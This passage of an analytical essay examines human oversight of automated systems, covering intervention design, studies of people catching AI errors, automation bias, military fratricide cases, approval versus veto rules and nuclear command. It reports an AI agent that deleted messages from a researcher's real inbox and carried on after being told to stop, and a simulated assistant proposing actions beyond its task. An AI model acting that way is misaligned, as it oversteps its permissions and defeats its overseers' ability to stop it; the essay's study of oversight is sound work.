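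Each figure is conditional on the links before it, so testers can't measure the four separately in easy conditions and multiply the results. A supervisor may judge clear photographs well and do much worse with the blurred image of a vehicle she has only just noticed. Improving one link can also weaken another. If she looks for two more seconds, she might judge better but have too little time left to act. Realistic figures have to come from experiments on how people supervise machines.

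The calculation covers only dives that ought to be stopped. A supervisor who aborted every dive would never wrongly let one through, but then there would be no point in launching the drone. Thomas Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, notes that emergency stops can cause costly interruptions and slow restarts, so people tend to avoid them and let the process run. A supervisor who suspects that the machine is wrong may therefore wait too long to be sure.

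### Other ways to intervene

Herrmann proposes giving people an option between letting a process run and shutting it down. He calls this an intervention, a temporary change after which the system takes over again. He sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require from the user, and covers both machines that run continuously and software that decides single cases. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them in a study of his own.

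| Level | In a continuous process | In decisions about cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause or reject | Automatic parking waits while a group of children passes | A purchase order waits until a storm is over |
| 2. Take over, or change one outcome | The driver steers until the car is past a construction site | A user enters special requirements for an emergency |
| 3. Change data or rules for the present situation | The car drives more slowly through fine scenery | Deliveries of certain goods lose their priority |
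| 4. Change something to see what happens | A user raises an alarm threshold to check whether a false warning stops | A route planner avoids one road to test whether transport gets faster |
| 5. Change how the system will act for a future period | A garden gets less water for several days | Certain types of order wait until a supplier renews its warranties |
| 6. Change several connected processes | Several household appliances wait for sunshine | An order waits for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

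The operator on the country road had only the abort button. With a pause function, she could have sent the drone back to circling while she looked at the minibus again. With manual control, she could have steered it away. A rule excluding long vehicles with side windows would have applied for the rest of the flight.

A pause also changes the order of the four links. With an emergency stop, the operator has to be fairly sure before she acts, because she may be giving up the mission. If she can pause the system without losing much, she needs only a suspicion and can do most of the judging afterwards. A pause might be the most useful thing a designer could offer an operator who has four seconds. A real truck may disappear under some trees while she decides, but that is usually easier to accept than killing a family.

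For the higher levels, people need to know why the system is going wrong. In one of Herrmann's examples, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. Its camera may be dirty, or the software may not treat such soil as something to avoid. The driver can stop the car without knowing the cause, but she needs to know it before she can sensibly change a rule. Herrmann wants an interface that lets people look selectively at what the process is doing, suggests possible interventions, and makes them quick to start and to undo. The first function helps people notice problems and the second helps them judge what to do, whereas people with only a stop button must do both unaided.

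Repeated interventions may be a sign that the system itself needs to change. If software wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of benefit fraud, officials could protect people by rejecting its conclusion in each file they read. They would have preventive control over those cases, but the software would keep making the same mistake. Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently in such a situation, and he calls this reconfiguration to distinguish it from intervention. If the officials lack the authority or technical skill to make that change, their veto is still useful but solves only part of the problem.

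### When stopping does the harm

An abort button can create danger when the system it stops is there to prevent harm. Herrmann gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which is meant to prevent serious rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake when the driver doesn't want it to, so some drivers switch it off. They occasionally forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of an accident. Herrmann proposes a button that interrupts the assistant for a set time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so.

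In missile defence, stopping a system can do much more harm. Imagine that a system protecting a town is tracking eleven objects and treats them all as incoming missiles. Ten are missiles, of which it would shoot down nine, and one is an airliner. The operator notices the airliner, judges correctly that the system must not fire at it, and presses a master switch, which stops the system in time to save the airliner. But all ten missiles then hit the town, instead of the one that would have got through.

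All four links held, but the stop was too broad. The operator needed a way to hold fire on one object while the system kept shooting at the others. Even if she had been wrong and the eleventh object was also a missile, holding fire on it alone would have let through at most one more missile. Nuclear command has a related problem, because arrangements that make it easy to block a launch can also block one the government has ordered.

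Herrmann's timed interruption would help only partly here. If the operator forgot to lift a master stop, a timer would turn the defence back on before the next salvo. But a timer on the hold protecting the airliner could run out while the plane was still in range, and the system would then treat it as a missile again.

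## How often human supervisors catch errors in practice

People who supervised software in a recent experiment did somewhat worse than the supervisor in the invented example, who stopped about half of the mistaken dives. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent, software that plans and writes code by itself, on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the required automatic checks in two others. In the last two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants repaired 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

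The experiment made supervision fairly easy. Participants had the full list of requirements and minutes rather than seconds to review the code. They could read and change it, run it on their own examples, and decide for themselves when they were satisfied. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They still missed the defect. Some made only generic checks, some never tried an example that would have exposed it, and some misread evidence of it.

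After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. So an army or a hospital can't learn much by asking its supervisors how sure they are. Time was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so working more slowly might not have caught as many defects as this difference suggests.

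Self-described beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. But their vigilance may have faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failure reported by the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the second figure could easily change in a larger study.

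### Errors that need knowledge to recognize

People checking an AI's work catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were. Participants corrected 82% of slips such as mistaking one digit for another, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of which figures count, although the rules were shown at the bottom of every screen.

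These participants mostly failed at judging because they lacked skill. Lack of effort doesn't seem to have been the problem, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect and participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. Attitudes mattered more, as people who thought well of AI let more errors through. Participants flagged slightly fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure, an effect that a designer could avoid by making it easy to object.

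Beck and colleagues' participants were not more careful later after three wrong suggestions at the start, but the programmers may have been briefly more alert after a failure. This may be because the coding checks reported the failure, while people reading the emissions tables had to find the errors themselves.

On the country road, a red frame around an empty patch of gravel would be like the confused digit, while one around a military truck now carrying wounded people under a truce would be like the harder error, because the operator would have to know something the picture doesn't show.

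### Approving an agent's actions

Asking for permission before every action doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group had to approve every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or be asked.

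People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%, and those who set their own rules blocked about 40%. The people who set their own rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they usually approved the action when asked. The table shows the share of people who approved each excessive action when the system asked them.

| Action beyond the task | Approval for everything | Model passes on some actions | Own rules |
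|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet for good | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

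The group that had to approve every action let 94% of the necessary ones go ahead, so its score didn't come from refusing actions indiscriminately. Its members spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly 8 seconds each. They had a plain description of every action and full authority to refuse it. Their errors were in judgment, and perhaps many asked whether an action seemed useful when they should have asked whether it was part of the task.

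The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because nobody's real money or messages were at stake and some participants may have wanted the insurance. Yan also recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment, which makes that group's poor result less certain.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason to expect such results. Someone who approves an agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might go wrong later. Current interfaces don't support that much work, and a person can hardly do it in eight seconds.

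Supervisors who catch an error may also need a working way to stop the system. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. She had noticed the error and judged it correctly, but nothing forced the agent to follow a plain-language instruction.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

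Wrong advice also affects doctors, who have professional knowledge that most of these participants lacked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

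Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Three recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so if those helped both groups equally, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT's advice.

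These physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, other reference works to consult, and complete authority over the diagnosis. They failed to notice the errors or misjudged them, and they had no sign of which recommendations to doubt.

A later trial supplied such a sign. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating from three other AI models with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light probably helped by showing physicians which cases needed more attention, though the trial tested it only together with the general accuracy figure. An error shared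 by all the models could also get a green light.

Earlier work had found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

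*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining the machine's reasons to people does not consistently help, and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong recommendation. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made decisions less accurate than they were with no advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, so removing the AI might not be an improvement overall.

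### Supervision in people's own work

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a problem that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies in oversight research generally. People may behave differently in their own jobs, where they know the work, care about the result, and may be held accountable for it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did work that matched their real jobs. Three other studies with such a match found much weaker bias than the rest.

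That comparison is a good reason not to apply the online workers' error rates to soldiers or doctors. But it doesn't show that experts are immune to such errors, since the studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. Dratsch's radiologists were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and wrong suggestions misled them badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

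*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart tracings from real patients that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected about three quarters of these wrong readings, a far better record than in most of the experiments. They accepted the other quarter, and about a tenth of all the cases led to unnecessary drugs. A trained clinician can examine the tracing itself, which is evidence independent of the computer's conclusion.

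*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a more recent trial, compared the notes of physicians who had an AI's assessment of their patients with those of physicians who had none. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that physicians did not copy the AI's assessments wholesale. But the comparison did not test how physicians would respond to a seriously wrong assessment, so it does not show how often they would catch one.

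### Taking over from a car

People supervising a moving vehicle also have limited time to respond. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of automated driving and found a mean take-over time of under three seconds. Drivers need 8 to 15 seconds on average to regain awareness of the situation, so they may be steering or braking well before they understand what is happening around them.

In March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The company employed an operator to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed the final seconds:

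- The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements whenever the classification changed.
- With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a dangerous situation but held off braking for another second, a delay that Uber had built in because of false alarms.
- It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.
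- The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber's operator had been looking down and returned her eyes to the road about a second before the crash. She had the training and authority to take over, but by the time she could notice the danger, she had too little time to act. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and criticized Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one.

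The car had data about something in the road for more than five seconds before it alerted anyone. If it had warned the driver at the start of that period, she might have had enough time to brake, even without fully understanding the scene. She would have needed more time to decide whether to refrain from braking. The operator on the country road has a similar difficulty because she can press abort within four seconds but may not be able to tell in that time whether she should.

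The NTSB's finding about the phone doesn't show how well a more disciplined person would have done over many uneventful hours. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, draw on a series of driving studies to argue that inattention is almost unavoidable when a task demands too little. They conclude that someone who lacks a fair opportunity to meet her obligations is less to blame for failing. That argument might excuse a driver whose mind wandered, but it is harder to apply to one who chose to look at her phone.

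When 24 people drove a simulator through six failures of partial automation, they reacted substantially faster if a warning came first, and the form of the warning made no clear difference. But remote supervisors of automated vehicles intervened more often when experimenters removed their visual alert, perhaps because they could no longer take its absence as a sign that all was well.

### Air defence and lists of targets

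American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal had also failed. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

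The crew had a minute to decide, but they lacked the information and skill to judge whether the system was right to classify the aircraft as a missile. The board noted that missing communications equipment kept them from seeing the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognizing general threats and had not covered threats specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms well enough. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if it had really been a missile.

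On 2 April a Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system displayed a false missile track. Here too, the crew had the authority to hold fire but too little reliable information to see why they should. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. The board recommended more operator involvement.

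Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and found the same pattern well beyond Patriot. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. To scrutinize such a decision, an operator needs to understand how the system works and where it is weak, know what is going on around it, and have enough time and independence to question its output. Their argument relies partly on well-known disasters, and armies rarely publish cases in which an operator correctly held fire, so it is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

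In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice from a human or an AI to identify aircraft in a simulated military task. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore be risky training if it gives soldiers confidence but little understanding of how systems fail. However, the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey in which no lives were at stake.

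In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that he said marked suspected militants for attack during the war in Gaza. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. One said he had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10%.

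The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from published records. If the officer's account is right, spending longer on the same check would have helped little, because any man the system had wrongly marked would still pass. The reviewers lacked information and perhaps practical authority, as well as time.

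### Whether technology closes off judgement

Cases like these seem to support the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who doubted in 2018 that people could keep meaningful control over weapons run by AI. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, she argues that these weapons' technical features gradually remove the room for human moral agency. She points to how people think at an interface, the data the system relies on, and how fast it works.

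Schwarz argues that people using an interface rely mainly on quick, automatic reasoning. They fit fragments into a familiar story, set doubts aside and fail to notice missing evidence. She allows that training and experience might correct this, but thinks AI makes it hard for operators to understand how the system works. The programmers' confident mistakes fit her description well. Yet more skilled programmers caught errors more often, and the physicians did better when given warnings about where to look. The tendency is strong, but design and training can reduce its effect, so the evidence doesn't support treating it as a fixed limit.

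Her argument about data is that a computer can label chairs and cats reliably, but friendship, enmity and social ties are much harder to turn into data, and the computer can't take account of anything outside its data. Even its programmers may not understand its calculations. The Tornado crew's missing view of the airspace supports the worry that people can't correct a machine when they see little beyond its output. The clinicians who rejected most of the wrong heart readings suggest a partial answer, because they could check the machine's conclusion without understanding how it worked. An officer with an independent source on a target could do something similar, but he may have no such source for most of the names on a long list.

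Schwarz's strongest argument concerns speed. She cites Phalanx and SeaRAM, ship defences that detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, and expects faster computers to leave no time for meaningful intervention. Nobody can supervise a single engagement in a fraction of a second. But the physicians had twelve minutes per case and the programmers had as long as they needed, so more time alone does not ensure that people catch errors. Commanders can sometimes make the judgement before launch, when there is time, but it may no longer fit the situation when the weapon strikes.

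These experiments measured whether people corrected mistakes when the researchers already knew the right answer. They did not measure moral agency, which is Schwarz's main concern. An officer could remove every wrongly identified man from a target list without considering whether the others should be killed, or he could think hard about that and still miss that the computer had the wrong man.

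## Approval, veto and the conflict between starting and stopping

The drone over the country road would strike unless its operator objected, so the passengers died because she hesitated for four seconds. If the software had needed her permission, the same hesitation would have saved them. But requiring permission would also have let many real trucks escape, because an operator who is too slow to stop a mistaken attack will usually also miss the chance to approve a correct one.

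Under an *approval rule*, a system acts only if a person says yes, while under a *veto rule*, it acts unless a person says no. Someone in the loop works under an approval rule, and someone on the loop works under a veto rule.

### What silence does

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 attacks, 50 of which would hit the wrong target. Suppose also that the operator answers in time in 80% of cases and that 90% of her answers are right. Both rates are the same whether the target is correct or wrong.

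She answers 40 of the 50 wrong proposals, refusing 36 and mistakenly accepting 4, and stays silent on the other 10. She answers 760 of the 950 right proposals, accepting 684 and mistakenly refusing 76, and stays silent on the other 190.

| | Approval rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong attacks stopped | 46 | 36 |
| Right attacks that go ahead | 684 | 874 |
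| Right attacks lost | 266 | 76 |

Her answers have the same effect under both rules. The results differ only because of the 200 proposals she doesn't answer, which all fail under the approval rule and go ahead under the veto rule. If she always answered, either rule would allow 5 wrong attacks and block 95 right ones.

With the approval rule, the army carries out 72% of the right attacks and stops 92% of the wrong ones. With the veto rule, it carries out 92% of the right attacks and stops 72% of the wrong ones. The army can therefore gain preventive control by giving up some productive control, or the reverse, without retraining the operator or changing the software that finds targets.

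The approval rule prevents 10 more wrong attacks than the veto rule, but also 190 more right ones, so it is better if a wrong attack is more than 19 times as bad as preventing a right one. That ratio seems easy to accept on the country road, where the army can look for the same truck tomorrow. In missile defence, failing to intercept a missile may kill people within a minute, which helps to explain why armed forces accept a veto rule there.

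The figure of 19 holds only if the operator is no more likely to stay silent on a wrong proposal than on a right one. In practice she probably runs out of time on the confusing cases, which may include more of the mistakes. If 20 of the 200 unanswered proposals were wrong, the approval rule would be better if a wrong attack was more than 9 times as bad as losing a right one. The approval rule also loses fewer attacks if the drone can keep circling while it waits for an answer, because some are only delayed.

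### Whether people judge alike when approving and objecting

The comparison also assumes that the operator judges equally well under both rules. One reason to doubt this comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who notes in *Negation and Abstention* that negative plans are generally easier to carry out than positive ones. There are countless ways to stay out of Sri Lanka, but going there requires doing something fairly specific. Under a veto rule, the operator can let an attack proceed by doing almost anything, but to stop it she has to make one particular movement in time. The approval rule reverses this. If she is tired or unsure, she may let the default outcome happen, and then the rules would differ by more than the table shows.

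Habit could narrow the gap. When 95 requests in 100 should be approved, approving may become automatic. Suppose that under the approval rule she still answers 80% of the time but refuses fewer of the wrong attacks she looks at. If she refuses less than 65% of them, more than 14 wrong attacks go ahead, which is more than would under a veto rule with her accuracy still at 90%. A drop that large is plausible, since the people who had to approve every action in Yan's experiment did worse than that. But Yan didn't test a veto rule, and under one the same people might have objected even less often than they refused.

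Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to object, but not what happened when someone didn't answer. A proper comparison of the two rules would give people the same cases and deadlines and change only that outcome. Until someone runs that comparison with trained operators, designers shouldn't assume that the 90% found under one rule would hold under the other.

The rules also leave different records. Under the approval rule, a person approved each of the 688 attacks that go ahead, even if some of those approvals were careless. Under a veto rule with only an abort button, 888 attacks go ahead, including 200 that nobody judged in time, and an investigator could not tell from the flight records which 200 they were. An army could fix this by adding a "no objection" button that records the operator's view without affecting the weapon.

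### "I fired" and "I did not veto"

Under a veto rule, an operator who mistakes a minibus for a truck can say afterwards, "I did not veto," which sounds milder than the "I fired" she would have to say under an approval rule. Philosophers call this the difference between making something happen and allowing it to happen. Bennett compares two ways of drawing this distinction and asks whether either matters morally in itself.

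Bennett's own test is how many of the ways a person could have moved would have led to the result. In one example, a man pushes a parked vehicle and it rolls over a cliff. Only a few of his possible movements would have sent it over, so he made it fall. In another, the vehicle is already rolling, and the man could stop it by putting a rock in its path but doesn't. Nearly everything he might have done would have ended in the same crash, so he allowed it. The rival test comes from the philosopher Alan Donagan, and Bennett restates it in his own terms as whether the result would have come about if the person had not exercised her agency at all.

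Both tests classify "I fired" as making the strike happen and "I did not veto" as allowing it. Under the approval rule, the strike depends on one specific movement by the operator and would not have happened if she had dozed off. Under the veto rule, almost any movement except pressing abort leads to the strike, which would have happened even if she had been asleep. Whether she makes the strike happen or allows it therefore depends on whether an engineer set the machine to fire or hold fire when she does nothing.

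The tests give different answers only in odd cases. In one, adapted from Bennett, the operator's finger rests on the approval button and she feels a twitch coming that would press it. She could hold the twitch back but lets it happen. By Bennett's test she makes the strike happen, because the strike required a specific movement. By Donagan's test she allows it, because the twitch would have come without any decision by her. Bennett expects most people to be unsure what to call such a case, and concludes that ordinary thinking draws on both ideas without ranking them.

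Bennett holds that his own distinction obviously has no basic moral significance. If a person's movement kills someone, it can't matter morally how many of the other movements open to that person would also have killed the victim. He is more careful about Donagan's distinction. He doesn't claim to have proved that it has no moral significance, but he thinks people who believe it matters should give a reason. Someone whose agency played no part in a death did nothing wrong. Bennett thinks it is a muddle to extend some of that innocence to someone who let a death happen that was coming anyway, because "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" is very different from "I had nothing to do with it".

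Those who think allowing harm is less bad than doing it could argue that otherwise almost everyone would be guilty of deaths they could have prevented by giving more to charity. That may be a good reason in ordinary life, but it hardly excuses an operator whose job is to stop wrong attacks. If approving an attack were much worse than failing to veto it, an army could make its operators less guilty by rewiring a button, even though they saw the same pictures and made the same mistakes. It seems better to judge an operator by what she could see, how much time she had and whether she was paying attention. Switching between approval and veto may affect all of these, and would then matter morally, though indirectly.

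"I did not veto" may also be an incomplete account of what an operator did. The operator on the country road launched the drone, and without that act nobody would have died. A colleague who took over her screen during the flight could say only that he had failed to stop it. An officer who cut the radio link just as the operator was about to abort would be in a worse position than either. In a similar case from Bennett, a man kicks away a rock that would have stopped the rolling vehicle. Bennett counts this as plainly a making, though one can also say that the man "allowed" the vehicle to roll on.

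### Weapons that must always work and never go off

The conflict between starting and stopping matters most for nuclear weapons. Military planners want *positive control*, meaning that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, and *negative control*, meaning that they never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called these two demands the "always/never dilemma" in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee.

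The demand for "always" comes from deterrence. An enemy that believes a first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis, so Feaver worries about weapons that "fail impotent" as well as weapons that fail dangerously. The demand for "never" exists because a single detonation, whether by accident or by an officer acting alone, could start an exchange that destroys whole countries.

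Code locks on nuclear weapons show how preventing unauthorized use can conflict with allowing authorized use. The American version, the permissive action link, keeps a warhead inert until someone enters the right code. In later models, too many wrong entries disable the warhead until a weapons plant has rebuilt it. The lock stops a thief, but it would also stop a loyal crew whose code arrived garbled or whose headquarters was destroyed before it could send one. A locked weapon is under an approval rule, so an enemy who can silence the people with the codes can prevent retaliation. The US Navy long did without these locks at sea, partly because it is hard to get messages to submarines, and relied on procedures that need several keys and much of the crew. In American missile silos, the unlocking code was reportedly set to eight zeros for years, which made the lock largely ineffective.

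Governments can restore "always" by authorising lower-level commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with the top. Feaver points out that this raises the risk of unauthorised use, or of use by someone confused in the middle of a battle. Tighter control from above can also backfire. In what he calls a "paradox of control", subordinates who find the restrictions unworkable invent ways around them that their superiors may not know about. Strict rules may then give leaders less preventive control than they think.

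The two demands don't always conflict. American commanders resisted code locks at first but came to accept them because locked weapons could be spread over many sites in a crisis. Spreading them out made them harder to destroy, and the locks kept them under central control. Feaver favours investments that give a president more time, such as better communications with advisers and missile defences that make it less urgent to respond. More time would help a president in the same way that answering every request helps the operator in the invented example. If she always answers, it doesn't matter whether silence means yes or no, though she still makes mistakes.

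Some governments may want to give up the power to stop a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable. An enemy knows that a leader who threatens a strike that would ruin his own country might back down at the last moment. The leader can't back down if he has handed the decision to a machine in advance.

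Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a news summary of the research article, describes an experiment with over 100 sitting British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had attacked Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version people would decide on the strike, and in the other an automated system would launch it on detecting the intervention. The automated threat made citizens over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants didn't change their position, and answering a survey is very different from making a cabinet decision. But even a modest effect might tempt a government to build such a system or pretend to have one.

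The Soviet Union built a less extreme system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to deter a first strike. If an attack had destroyed the leadership, Perimeter could under certain conditions pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. The leaders' silence would have changed who could approve a launch, but it would not have counted as approval.

### Why one person's guarantee rules out another's veto

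Stit logic, named for "sees to it that", can state part of this conflict exactly. In this logic, a person can guarantee a result if she has a choice that brings it about whatever everyone else chooses. The logic assumes that any choice open to one person can be combined with any choice open to another at the same moment. If a president could guarantee a launch and a general could guarantee that there is none, both could act at once, and there would be both a launch and no launch. That is impossible, so at most one of them can have such a guarantee.

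If two officers must both turn a key to launch a weapon, either can prevent the launch, but neither can launch alone. If one key is enough, either officer can launch and neither can stop the other. Adding people whose consent is required therefore makes a launch easier to prevent, while adding people who can act alone makes it easier to ensure.

Real chains of command rarely give anyone a strict guarantee of the outcome, since a president acts through people who could refuse. In *The ethics of controllability as influenceability*, Sartor and Lorini (2021) use stit logic to analyse influence over people or machines that still make their own choices. They work out when such influence amounts to control over whether positive and negative values are realised, and who is then responsible for what the influenced agent does.

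It makes sense to treat the two kinds of value separately, because an influence that secures a good result can be the wrong one for blocking a bad result. Drilling crews to obey quickly makes them more likely to carry out a justified order. It may also make them less likely to refuse an illegal one, although American forces also train crews to refuse illegal orders. Feaver considers these human questions more important than the locks. A president who wants both results needs crews who will carry out justified orders and refuse illegal ones, and simply making crews more obedient or more cautious will not achieve that.

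### Promises of human control over nuclear use

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called China's agreement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

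Both promises rule out a machine that launches by itself. Feaver says such a machine has been technically possible for decades, but every generation of strategic leaders has thought it foolhardy. The American promise goes further because it also covers the information that reaches the president. A government could comply with the wording of the 2024 promise while software selected which warnings and options a president received.

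By late 2026 the promises were still mostly statements of principle. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, calls for security agreements that turn the broad political principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. The US Defense Department was reviewing its guidance on nuclear use that summer. Under secretary Elbridge Colby said this was not a broad strategy review like the one in 2022, according to Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek account of that newspaper's reporting. His remarks concerned the options a president should have in a regional war, so they are weak evidence about the pledge on human control.

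Work on early-warning systems could change what human control amounts to. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that American systems still rely on human operators to interpret signals and assess threats, while the Pentagon is exploring AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Fewer false alarms would make a mistaken launch less likely. But a filter strict enough to remove nearly all of them might also discard a real missile, so its designers face the always/never dilemma when they set the threshold.

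Agahi also warns that a system may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a genuine threat. A president with a few minutes and one machine-made assessment would have full authority to say no but might have little basis for doing so, especially if automation bias had already affected the officers briefing him.

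## Shared control between people and machines

A president who relies on a single machine-made assessment shares control with the software that selected it and the officers who presented it. Sharing control can give people more of it than they would have alone or leave them with almost none, depending largely on who can override whom.

### Three ways to divide control

Engineers apply the term "shared control" to many different designs. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) noted in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that there was little consensus even on what counts as shared control. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) worked towards a common framework in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, which also covers traded control, where person and machine take turns. Shared control in the broad sense, where several parties divide control of one process, has at least three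 arrangements.

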